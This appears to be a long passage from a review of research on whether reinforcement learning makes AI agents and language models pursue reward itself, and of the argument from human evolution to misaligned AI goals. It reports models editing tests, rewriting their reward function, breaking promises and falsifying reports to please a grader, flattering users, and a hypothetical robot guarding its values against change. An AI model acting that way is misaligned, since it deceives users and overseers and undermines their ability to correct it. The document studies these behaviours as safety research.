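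Brown and Young's finding may not hold for language models. They trained each agent once, with one type of network and in at most two stages, and every agent could come across either object by chance. A language model is trained in many stages, and an early stage can determine which behaviours a later one can reward. In the experiments with Alice and Bob, for example, imitation training came first and produced the only two policies that reinforcement learning could then select from.

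## Whether agents come to pursue reward itself

Reward is the one thing all training tasks have in common, so an agent that wanted reward would have a reason to do well at all of them. Many researchers have assumed that capable agents would come to want it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that this assumption misunderstands what reward does, and proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater" instead.

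### The pizza test

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. His example is eating pizza, which normally releases reward in the brain. Given a choice between the reward without the pizza and the pizza without the reward, a reward optimizer takes the reward. The definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so a network could be a reward optimizer without representing reward anywhere.

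People may be closer to reward optimizers than the essay's main argument suggests. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over pizza that gave them no pleasure. But he doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signal, and says he doesn't know how the two are related.

### From updates to motives

Turner's argument starts from the learning rule. He originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, because the original claim isn't true of policy gradients in general. Under either wording, an update can build a habit or a desire without making the agent desire reward.

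His next premise is that the result depends on what the agent was already doing. Someone about to eat might be thinking that the pizza shop is nearby, that it will be fun to see friends, or that the pizza will be rewarding. Only the last thought is about reward, and training can't strengthen it unless it occurs. Turner expected an agent early in training to have no such thoughts. When a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting litter in a bin, the robot's network is processing images of litter, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise litter and pick it up.

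Turner argued that by the time the robot understands the button, it already cares about putting litter away. The robot can predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing until it stopped tidying up, which is a bad outcome by its current standards, so it leaves the button alone. The same reasoning would protect almost any aim the robot had acquired first. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, in which case it would be seeking power rather than reward.

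Turner argued that textbook proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward don't refute this, because their assumptions fail in the real world. In value iteration, for example, a table stores an estimated value for every situation, and the program repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave enough reward, its value would eventually spread back far enough that the learner would travel to get it. But real agents never try most of the actions open to them, and one that tried them all would soon destroy itself.

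Turner concluded that trained agents would probably not value reward primarily and for its own sake. He expected them to have weaker, secondary desires for it, and accepted that some training methods might produce real reward optimisers. He also concluded that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of how good each outcome is, so designers should ask what agents will learn from a reward instead of looking for one that would be safe to maximise.

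### When selection favours wanting reward

Critics object that because training selects for high reward, it must select for agents that want reward. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for agents that want anything else that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents that want reward, the goal or red objects will all do equally well.

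This answer is right as long as the three coincide, but a flawed reward separates them, as in the example of the faulty programming test. An agent that wants reward itself has a reason to exploit every error it can find in the grader, whereas an agent that wants something correlated with reward will miss some of them. Turner's answer is therefore strongest when the reward is accurate, and the boat race shows that designers can easily get the reward wrong.

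Some systems also fall outside Turner's argument because they plan for reward explicitly. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward by definition, but doubts that real systems come to resemble it as they improve. Engineers can also build a program that learns a model to predict reward, then uses it to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. In September 2023 Turner added a note that his essay is about policy gradient methods that don't plan with such a model.

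Even a planner of this sort need not want to change its own reward signal. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagines a health assistant whose reward is calculated from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. If the assistant treats this calculation as fixed, it might force the user to exercise without end, which its designers didn't intend, but it would not tamper with the signal. If it treats the calculation as something in the world that it can change, it might instead set its reward to infinity.

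Meta-learning can also produce an agent that pursues reward. The agents that Wang and colleagues trained could observe their payouts, and their frozen weights contained a rule for getting more of them. If such an agent received payouts for pulling a useless lever, it would presumably keep pulling, and so count as a reward optimizer. But it would be pursuing a number in its input, and would continue to do so even if the training program no longer used that number to update the weights.

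Researchers also select among training methods. If a method produces agents that settle on an early aim and stop exploring, those agents earn less reward than they could, and developers will look for a better method. Over time this favours algorithms, networks and tasks that bring agents closer to the maximum reward. A commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target* agrees that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but questions whether they would depart from reward in the specific ways Turner described. Selection by researchers makes large departures less likely to last. It doesn't show that the agents want reward, because researchers would also be satisfied with an agent that earned the maximum reward because it cared about its tasks.

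### What Turner has withdrawn

Turner no longer applies his premise about early training to language models, since pretraining has already taught them about reward. Partly for this reason, he now thinks models are more likely to pursue reward directly than he thought in 2022. He also worries that pretraining teaches models a stereotype of clever AIs that chase reward, and that a model that sees itself as a clever AI may act out that stereotype. Language models have also proved much easier to steer than he expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could perhaps get one just by telling a model to prioritise reward.

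He still maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. These are claims about what reward is, so no experiment on a particular model could overturn them. He also still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal, and he has specified what would prove him wrong.

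The first of his two predictions fails if someone publishes a credible result showing a model that meets three conditions. When the model can either complete a task or get more reward, but not both, it must choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. This preference must come from standard reinforcement learning, with no instructions or demonstrations that teach the model to maximise reward. The model must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by rewriting the reward code or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

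The second prediction fails only if there is also evidence that the model wasn't acting out a stereotype. For example, the effect might appear in a model that had never read about AI, or persist after stereotypes about misbehaving AI were reliably removed. A credible analysis could also trace the effect to reinforcement learning alone.

These predictions are harder to disprove than ones based on the pizza test, because they include a condition about influencing the reward signal. An agent could choose reward over the task every time, and so be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, without influencing the process that assigns the reward.

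### Gaming a task and tampering with the signal

People often cite cheating by language models as evidence against Turner. He replies that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour: gaming the specification, as when a model writes the expected answers to a test into its code, and pursuing the reward signal, as when a model rewrites its reward function to return the largest possible number. Nearly all the cheating that researchers have observed is of the first kind.

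Carson Denison and colleagues tested for the second kind in 2024. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function, which they had not had in training. By Turner's count, the models did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He takes this as support for his prediction, since they almost never tampered even though their training had pushed them towards it.

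*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds more cause for concern in the same experiment, because neither retraining the models not to game tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. But the review also notes that the sequence of tasks was artificial and may not arise in ordinary training.

The low rate is good evidence that tampering isn't the usual result of learning to game tasks, at least in models from that time. It is weaker evidence that the models weren't pursuing reward, because a model that was might have left the code alone if it expected to be caught or never considered rewriting it. Turner himself noted that there was no experimental data on models that pursue reward without tampering.

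A model's written reasoning can't settle whether it pursues reward itself either. If a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating text about AI from its training data. It might also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

### A race between reward-seeking and local skill

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when reasoning about reward should become common. It divides attempts at a task into those in which the agent reasons about what will earn reward and those in which it doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt and $s$ the average reward from such attempts. Let $l$ be the average reward from the others, which rely on local skill, meaning methods learned for that task. The expected reward is

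$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. The model writes each as a sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, of a number that training adjusts, so that $p = \sigma(z)$, $s = \sigma(x)$ and $l = \sigma(y)$. Gradient ascent on $R$ then gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha_z\,p(1-p)(s-l)$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_y\,(1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

The three constants $\alpha$, called learnabilities, set how quickly each number responds to training. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more than local skill. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it.

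Suppose all the learnabilities are 1, and the agent reasons about reward in 1 per cent of attempts, earning 0.6 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. At first $y$ rises at a rate of 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.238, while $z$ rises at only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.002. The local skill gets 99 per cent of the practice, so it will probably catch up long before reward-seeking becomes common. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a large enough advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if it starts with no advantage but improves much faster once the agent tries it.

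Training on many tasks changes the race, because an improvement on one task may carry over to others. If there are $N$ equally similar tasks and a fraction $c$ of each improvement carries over to every other task, the learnability effectively becomes

$$\alpha\,[1 + (N-1)\,c]$$

The fraction $c$ can differ between the habit of reasoning about reward, skill at reward-seeking and local skill. Suppose the habit carries over completely between tasks and local skill doesn't carry over at all. Then $z$ and $y$ would start rising at the same rate with 120 tasks, or with 1,200 if the agent initially reasoned about reward in only 0.1 per cent of attempts. Equal starting rates don't guarantee that reward-seeking will prevail, but they show why training on a wider variety of tasks favours it.

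*Physics of RL* simulated training to its end and found a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more tasks it took for reward-seeking to win, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. This also held when some tasks were more alike than others, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as local skill.

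Turner anticipated this possibility in 2022. He wrote that if an agent were trained both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks might reinforce its reasoning about reward, while each task would reinforce only its own specific skills. But he added that training would equally favour agents that simply did the rewarded activities.

The toy model makes several assumptions that its author considers unrealistic. It treats every attempt as either involving reward-seeking or not. Skill at either kind of attempt can eventually earn full reward, and getting better at one kind doesn't help with the other. It also assumes that the agent trains on all the tasks at once and that improvements from different tasks add up.

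The assumption that the two skills are separate is especially doubtful, because an agent that knows its grader rewards valid proofs still has to be able to write one. *Physics of RL* suggests that if local skill helped reward-seeking, but not the other way round, reward-seeking would become dominant more easily. A commenter argues that in such a case training might just improve the local skill, since reasoning about the grader would be extra work that added little. The commenter also points out that arithmetic carries over between many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied tasks therefore favour general methods, and reward-seeking is only one of them. Nobody has yet fitted these equations to the training of a real language model.

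### When honest work starts out more common

How often a model reasons about reward at the start of reinforcement learning depends on its earlier training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how such differences affect reinforcement learning. In one example, a model receives an average reward of 0.8 for completing tasks honestly, 1.0 for cheating, and 0 for failing.

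Suppose the agent starts by failing 60 per cent of the time, working honestly 30 per cent and cheating 10 per cent. With rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 respectively, the average reward is 0.34. The ordinary gradient raises the logit of honest work by 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.138 and that of cheating by 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.066, so honest work spreads faster at first, although it earns less. Once nearly every attempt is honest, the average reward approaches 0.8 and honest work no longer earns more than average, so cheating takes over if training continues long enough.

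Chance also matters, because training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, a few early cheats sometimes sent a model towards cheating from a starting point where the exact gradient would have led to honest work.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model tries to do what its grader rewards, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used this idea to measure reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). By "grader" they mean anything that scores or monitors a model, during or after training.

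The researchers trained the model further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if a certain claim about the grader were true. Telling the model in its prompt what the grader wants would have been simplest, but models often reason that such a prompt may be a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The roughly 4,600 documents for each claim described what graders and other people prefer, but not how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

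A second difficulty is that a helpful model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. To rule this out, the documents always set the grader against someone else. For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the opposite. The measure is

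$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often a copy's work has feature $f$. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. In the second term, their preferences are swapped. The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the other party, and about zero for one that ignores both.

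To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its role poorly, and note that it was built from a model that already favoured the grader.

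They then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The checkpoints differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on the short Python problems and on a test involving a promise, but mixed on two of the other main tests.

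### Breaking a promise

In the promise test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its coding task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
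|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Learning that the grader rewarded completion barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke the promise, whereas learning that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking. A natural explanation is that reinforcement learning had already taught the model to expect rewards for finishing tasks. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, which set it had read again made a much larger difference to the late checkpoint than to the early one.

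The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where they could earn reward by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking more readily. The documents didn't mention the cheats that either model had learned, so the models seem to have acquired a broader tendency to favour the grader as well as a habit of editing tests.

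The gap could instead have grown during the o3 run because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or because they reasoned for longer and so were more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found that they did not account for the results. The relative stability of the conflicts without a grader also counts against them. But the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents might have changed the models in unnoticed ways.

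Studies of models' internals provide some independent support. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited tasks differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic altered the model's internal representation of its grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. As with the edits to the Sokoban agents' plans, this is evidence that the model used the representation. It doesn't show that the model would put the grader before its developers, which the study of o3 tested.

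### What is left of Turner's claims

The late o3 checkpoint's 9 per cent result comes close to a pizza test. After learning that keeping the promise would earn reward and finishing the task would not, the model gave up the task about nine times in ten. A model that valued promises would have done the same, but this checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that finishing the task would earn the reward, so valuing promises can't be the main explanation for its behaviour.

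This is strong evidence against Turner's 2022 expectation that reward would be only a secondary motive, at least for this model on these tasks. It also fits his later concession that language models begin reinforcement learning with ideas about reward that training can strengthen. It doesn't refute his remaining predictions, which are about whether a model would interfere with the reward signal, because the tests measured only how far the model would go to please the grader. Developers have reason to worry about both behaviours, since a model that lies whenever it expects a grader to reward lying is dangerous even if it never tampers with the reward code.

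The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses reward to get something else, such as protection from further changes to its values. Both would follow the grader in these tests, but the second would have no reason to continue once graders could no longer affect what it cared about. Honestly offering the model control of its own training could in theory separate the two cases. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that this is difficult in practice. Almost any mention of reward led the model to reason at length about the test's real purpose and what its designers wanted it to think, and that reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

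Reinforcement learning also doesn't inevitably produce reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3's training may not have made it a reward-seeker, which would fit the idea that the outcome depends on the amount and variety of training, or the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that this makes a null result on a new model hard to interpret.

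Falling rates of cheating are also hard to interpret. According to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But Meinke (2026), who supervised the o3 study, points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model can seek reward without cheating. It might consider writing the expected answers into its code, but solve the problem properly because it concludes that a grader would probably catch the cheating. Conversely, the boat that circled for points exploited its reward without any concept of a grader. Meinke therefore treats cheating and reward-seeking as separate properties. If the newest models cheat less because their graders have become better at catching them, they may be seeking reward as much as before.

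## The argument from evolution to misaligned goals

Until recently, researchers had few trained systems whose aims they could test in this way, so they often argued from human evolution, the one case in which selection had already produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, yet many humans now choose to have few children or none. By analogy, training that favours helpful behaviour might produce an AI system with a goal other than helping.

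### The argument and its two strengths

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of this argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He pointed out that before the twentieth century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how successfully an organism passes on its genes, through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them. People also feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms.

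Hubinger and colleagues restated the argument in terms of machine learning. Plants and most other organisms follow heuristics that natural selection has chosen. People also search for ways to get what they want, so they can do things with no precedent in evolution, such as building computers. But they don't search for ways to spread their genes, so their new behaviour can be bad for passing on those genes. The paper's example is a decision not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but add that it probably won't survive intense scrutiny.

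Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put much more weight on it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses the example of squirrels that hide nuts. A squirrel that did this in order to reproduce would have to understand winter, hunger and mating, but its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain capable of that. An urge to hide nuts was much easier to evolve. Similarly, a taste for sugar was easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition. It led our ancestors to nutritious food but now leads people to junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, to pick up similar shortcuts, because it strengthens whatever improves behaviour most easily.

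The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured reproductive success.
2. Humans do not mainly want reproductive success.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in whatever respect caused this mismatch.
4. Therefore, trained AI systems will want something other than what they were trained for.

The weak conclusion is that an agent's goals *can* differ from the criterion that selected it, which a single clear example is enough to prove. The strong conclusion is that they almost certainly *will* differ, and by enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strong one, and expect human extinction as a side effect of an AI pursuing something we would find pointless. One example can't show how often a mismatch happens, so defending the strong conclusion requires a reason to think that the mismatch in humans had a general cause that is also present in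 AI training.

### A separate claim about sudden capabilities

Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many fields and the methods that kept its goals acceptable stop working. Supporters of this idea cite human evolution as a precedent, because civilisation arose very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In that time, natural selection makes one small change to the mix of genes. Once humans could teach their children, some of this learning began to accumulate. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of it reached the next generation, culture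 would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

AI developers have no similar reserve of wasted learning to draw on, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than to breed millions of learners and delete each one. Pope mentions an experimental method that put 10 to 40 times as much computation into an inner learning process as into the outer one that shaped it, but later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

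Pope still thinks that progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that both processes closely resemble humans teaching other humans. He also argued that many fast copies of a human-level researcher could speed up progress by orders of magnitude. AI systems already do some of the research at the companies that build them.

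This dispute leaves open what goals a trained system will have, because an AI system could have the right or the wrong goal whether it improves gradually or suddenly. Pope discusses goals only in a short part of his essay, and he later admitted that this part fitted in "somewhat awkwardly".

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine another related argument, made by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argues that AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. His argument is about competition among AI systems, whereas the argument from contraception is about how training shapes a single system.

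### Whether natural selection selects for fitness

Kaj Sotala objects to the premise that natural selection favoured reproductive success. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he imagines breeding moths for a light colour. He starts with 100 moths, in which 60 per cent of the copies of a colour gene are the light version.

| Copies of the gene | Moths | Allowed to breed |
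|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 |
| One light, one dark | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 |

If each breeding moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. Dividing the new number by the old gives a fitness of 45 for the light version and 32.5 for the dark. The breeder was selecting for lightness, but these values measure only how strong the selection was. They would be the same if birds had eaten the missing moths.

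Work on evolutionary theory supports this part of the objection. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. That explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Sotala adds that the favoured traits keep changing. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can kill their rivals. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, which leaves the population vulnerable to the toxin again. Sotala concludes that we should expect evolved minds to want the particular things that selection favoured, such as the survival of their children, rather than fitness itself, and in general they do.

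One reply is that gradient descent has no goals either. In the replicator equation, biologists use fitness where machine learning researchers use reward. If fitness only measures how strongly selection favoured a trait, then reward only measures how strongly training favoured a behaviour, which is how Turner describes it. The resemblance still holds, and the premise needs only a small correction: traits spread to the extent that they led to more copies of themselves. This also explains why the favoured colour changes in the wild, where no breeder chooses it. Dark moths spread when soot blackened the trees because they were then more likely to survive.

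The objection weakens the strong form more, because it shows that the size of the mismatch depends on how we describe the criterion. Zack Davis makes this point in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about AI, and Doomimir, who is not. Farmers breed cows for milk, and nobody insists that the farmers are really selecting for fitness. Simplicia argues that by the same standard, humans were selected to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and that they still want to do most of these things.

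For AI, the corresponding prediction is that a coding model rewarded for passing tests will develop a goal close to passing tests. Sotala would count this as successful training, but the developers, who wanted software without bugs, might not. His observation is therefore reassuring to the extent that developers can reward what they want. He also notes that developers, unlike nature, can keep the criterion constant, but a constant criterion doesn't guarantee stable results. A program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself is always rewarded for winning, yet the tactics that win change as its opponents improve.

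### Whether humans want to reproduce

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim about human desires in *A lot of people want kids*, another part of the supplement. They observe that sperm banks have to pay donors, although a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would pay to donate. Few tyrants have used their power to father thousands of children. In the most industrialised regions, births fell from roughly three or four per woman in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023.

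We can read these facts as tests like those psychologists use on rats. Contraception breaks the link between sex and children, much as an experimenter can break the link between a lever and food. People remain interested in sex, so they don't want it only as a means of having children. Couples who can't conceive through sex often try something else, such as fertility treatment, so they do want children as an outcome and will change their methods to get them. Few men seek to become sperm donors, which suggests that people don't want copies of their genes in the same way.

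In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell disagrees about what counts as success. He measures it by the number of copies of a species' genes, and points out that humans are then more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we might find the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out this way. He also cites the old nobility's concern with bloodlines as a sign that some people deliberately pursued something like genetic fitness.

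A commenter on Cannell's essay objects that selection raises a gene's relative frequency, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a population carries gene A. Carriers leave $1.1 - 0.3p$ offspring on average, and the others leave $1 - 0.3p$. Carriers always leave more offspring, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. By then each individual leaves only 0.8 offspring on average, and the population shrinks by a fifth every generation. A gene can therefore succeed under natural selection while its species dies out, so a large population isn't direct evidence that selection produced what it selected for.

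Cannell replies that species compete as well as genes, and that humans have done well by any reasonable measure. Even if he is right, a large population doesn't show what its members want, since farming and medicine could have made a species numerous even if its members cared mainly about comfort and status. He also concedes that no one would be here to discuss this if humans had died out early, which makes our survival weaker evidence than it appears.

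Sotala's evidence about families is more relevant because it concerns choices. He argues that people limited their families long before modern contraception, by means including infanticide and neglect. Children are a burden to foragers, who have small families, and an asset to farmers, who have large ones. On this view, natural selection gave humans a way of weighing children against other needs, and modern people still use it. Sotala mentions Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers.

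If so, low birth rates don't show that human desires have changed. The argument from evolution doesn't depend on such a change, since Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the same desires now have different effects, as the taste for sugar does. Sotala's evidence undermines the popular version of the argument, in which humans wanted only sex and children were a side effect until the invention of the pill.

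Yudkowsky and Soares also ask whether parents would accept a treatment that replaced all the DNA in their children's cells with other molecular machinery and made them immune to disease. They think most eventually would, and conclude that people care about children and not about genes. Soares asks a similar question in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, where the children move to silicon. The example is less decisive than it looks, because natural selection spreads inherited traits, and DNA is the usual way of passing them on. If the treated children could pass on their parents' traits by other means, those traits would continue to spread.

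Katja Grace goes further in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, suggesting that natural selection in its broadest sense favours anything that tends to exist, and that humans are "weirdly aligned" with it. But a broader criterion makes the comparison less informative, because a flourishing species is less likely to fail it, whatever its members want.

The premise is true as stated, since few people make spreading their genes their main aim. But it leaves out how much many people want one of the main components of genetic fitness. Soares himself mentions the counterargument that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's genetic fitness, because evolution would already have made it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that partial agreement wouldn't be enough in an AI, because a system that cared about kindness only as much as people care about genetic fitness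 might eventually invent something that was to kindness what birth control is to reproduction.

### Whether AI training is similar enough

Pope objects to comparing evolution with AI training, first because they adjust different things. Natural selection changes genes, which specify a brain that then learns for itself, and evolution can't intervene if the brain learns the wrong thing. AI training adjusts the network that will act. In a passage quoted in *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution*, he adds that developers can choose an AI system's training data and decide what reward to give each of its actions, and that evolution can do neither.

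Pope also denies that modern humans are like a trained system in a new environment. The CoinRun agent was the same network before and after researchers moved the coin, but the brain of someone born in 1990 has learned in a modern environment from the start. He therefore describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs on different data, and he would expect them to behave differently even if training always worked perfectly.

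Mowshowitz accepts that this would explain the difference, but he doesn't find it reassuring. If a system's goals depend heavily on its data and training conditions, then developers who keep training more capable systems on new data should expect new results each time. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence from evolution, because it doesn't depend on any facts about humans.

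Another disagreement concerns the size of the genome. A whole brain has to develop from about 3 billion DNA letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this limit helped make humans honest. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that built real friends were simpler than genes that encoded a complete guide to faking friendship whenever that was useful. A network trained by gradient descent can store far more patterns and doesn't need that shortcut, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI values to be further from ours.

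This argument also weakens their own prediction. If gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate patterns, it has less need of compact drives, including harmful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the language models of 2024 consisted largely of shallow patterns, though they found those of 2025 less shallow. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a reason why training might still produce systems that search for ways to reach a goal. Their toy model assumes that the training process has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the set of candidates still in the running. There are $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs a different policy. The trained system can do $x$ bits of searching for itself whenever it acts, but building that ability costs the training process $f(x)$ bits. The best amount of internal search is then

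$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

Training has to divide its effort among all the situations, while a system that searches can put its full effort into the one it faces. Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 kinds of situation, the best value of $x$ is 5, and internal search raises the total optimisation in each situation from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 100 kinds, the best value is 50, and the total rises from 100 bits to 125. Hubinger and colleagues use this to explain why plants follow simple built-in rules while animals with nervous systems work things out, though they acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications. The model gives a reason, independent of genes, to expect search in AI systems trained on varied tasks, but it doesn't predict what those systems will search for.

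Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply to Pope is that training still selects on outward behaviour. Developers can see a model's answers but don't know what produces them. The training data also fit both "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". This underdetermination lets unintended goals survive training, and direct control over weights doesn't remove it. More varied data can reduce it, as moving the cheese in some of the mazes did.

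They offer sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter their users, as evidence that this is already happening. But they also write that training often reinforced flattery. If so, these models developed a drive that matches their reward, and the mismatch is between the reward and what developers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues call that mismatch a failure of outer alignment, and use "inner alignment" for the match between the reward and the system's own goal. Although sycophancy is good evidence that developers don't always get what they want, it is poor evidence that systems develop goals that differ from what training rewards.

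### Dogs, hens and selective breeding

Some critics think selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues this in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, on the grounds that a breeder, like a developer, has a purpose, chooses what to select for and can change that choice when the results are disappointing. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia points to loyal dogs and meaty livestock, and says dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness would probably still be roughly friendly once they became cleverer than us.

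Doomimir answers with cases where breeding went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate larvae instead of insects that bred less. Farmers who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia replies that these breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting for. That seems right about the hens, since selecting whole coops by their total output would have removed the advantage of bullying. Breeding thus supports a more moderate conclusion than natural selection does, namely that the result depends on how well someone chooses and checks the selection criterion.

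Simplicia also argues that AI training can be much more exact than breeding. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, so a species may acquire strange drives that happen to do so. Pretraining gives a language model billions of examples of the output it should produce, which leaves far less room for a strange solution. Doomimir responds that developers then immediately apply reinforcement learning. A single reward at the end of a long task is sparse feedback too. Simplicia answers that developers often penalise the model for moving far from its pretrained behaviour. The strength of her answer depends on how much reinforcement learning developers apply and how large they make the penalty.

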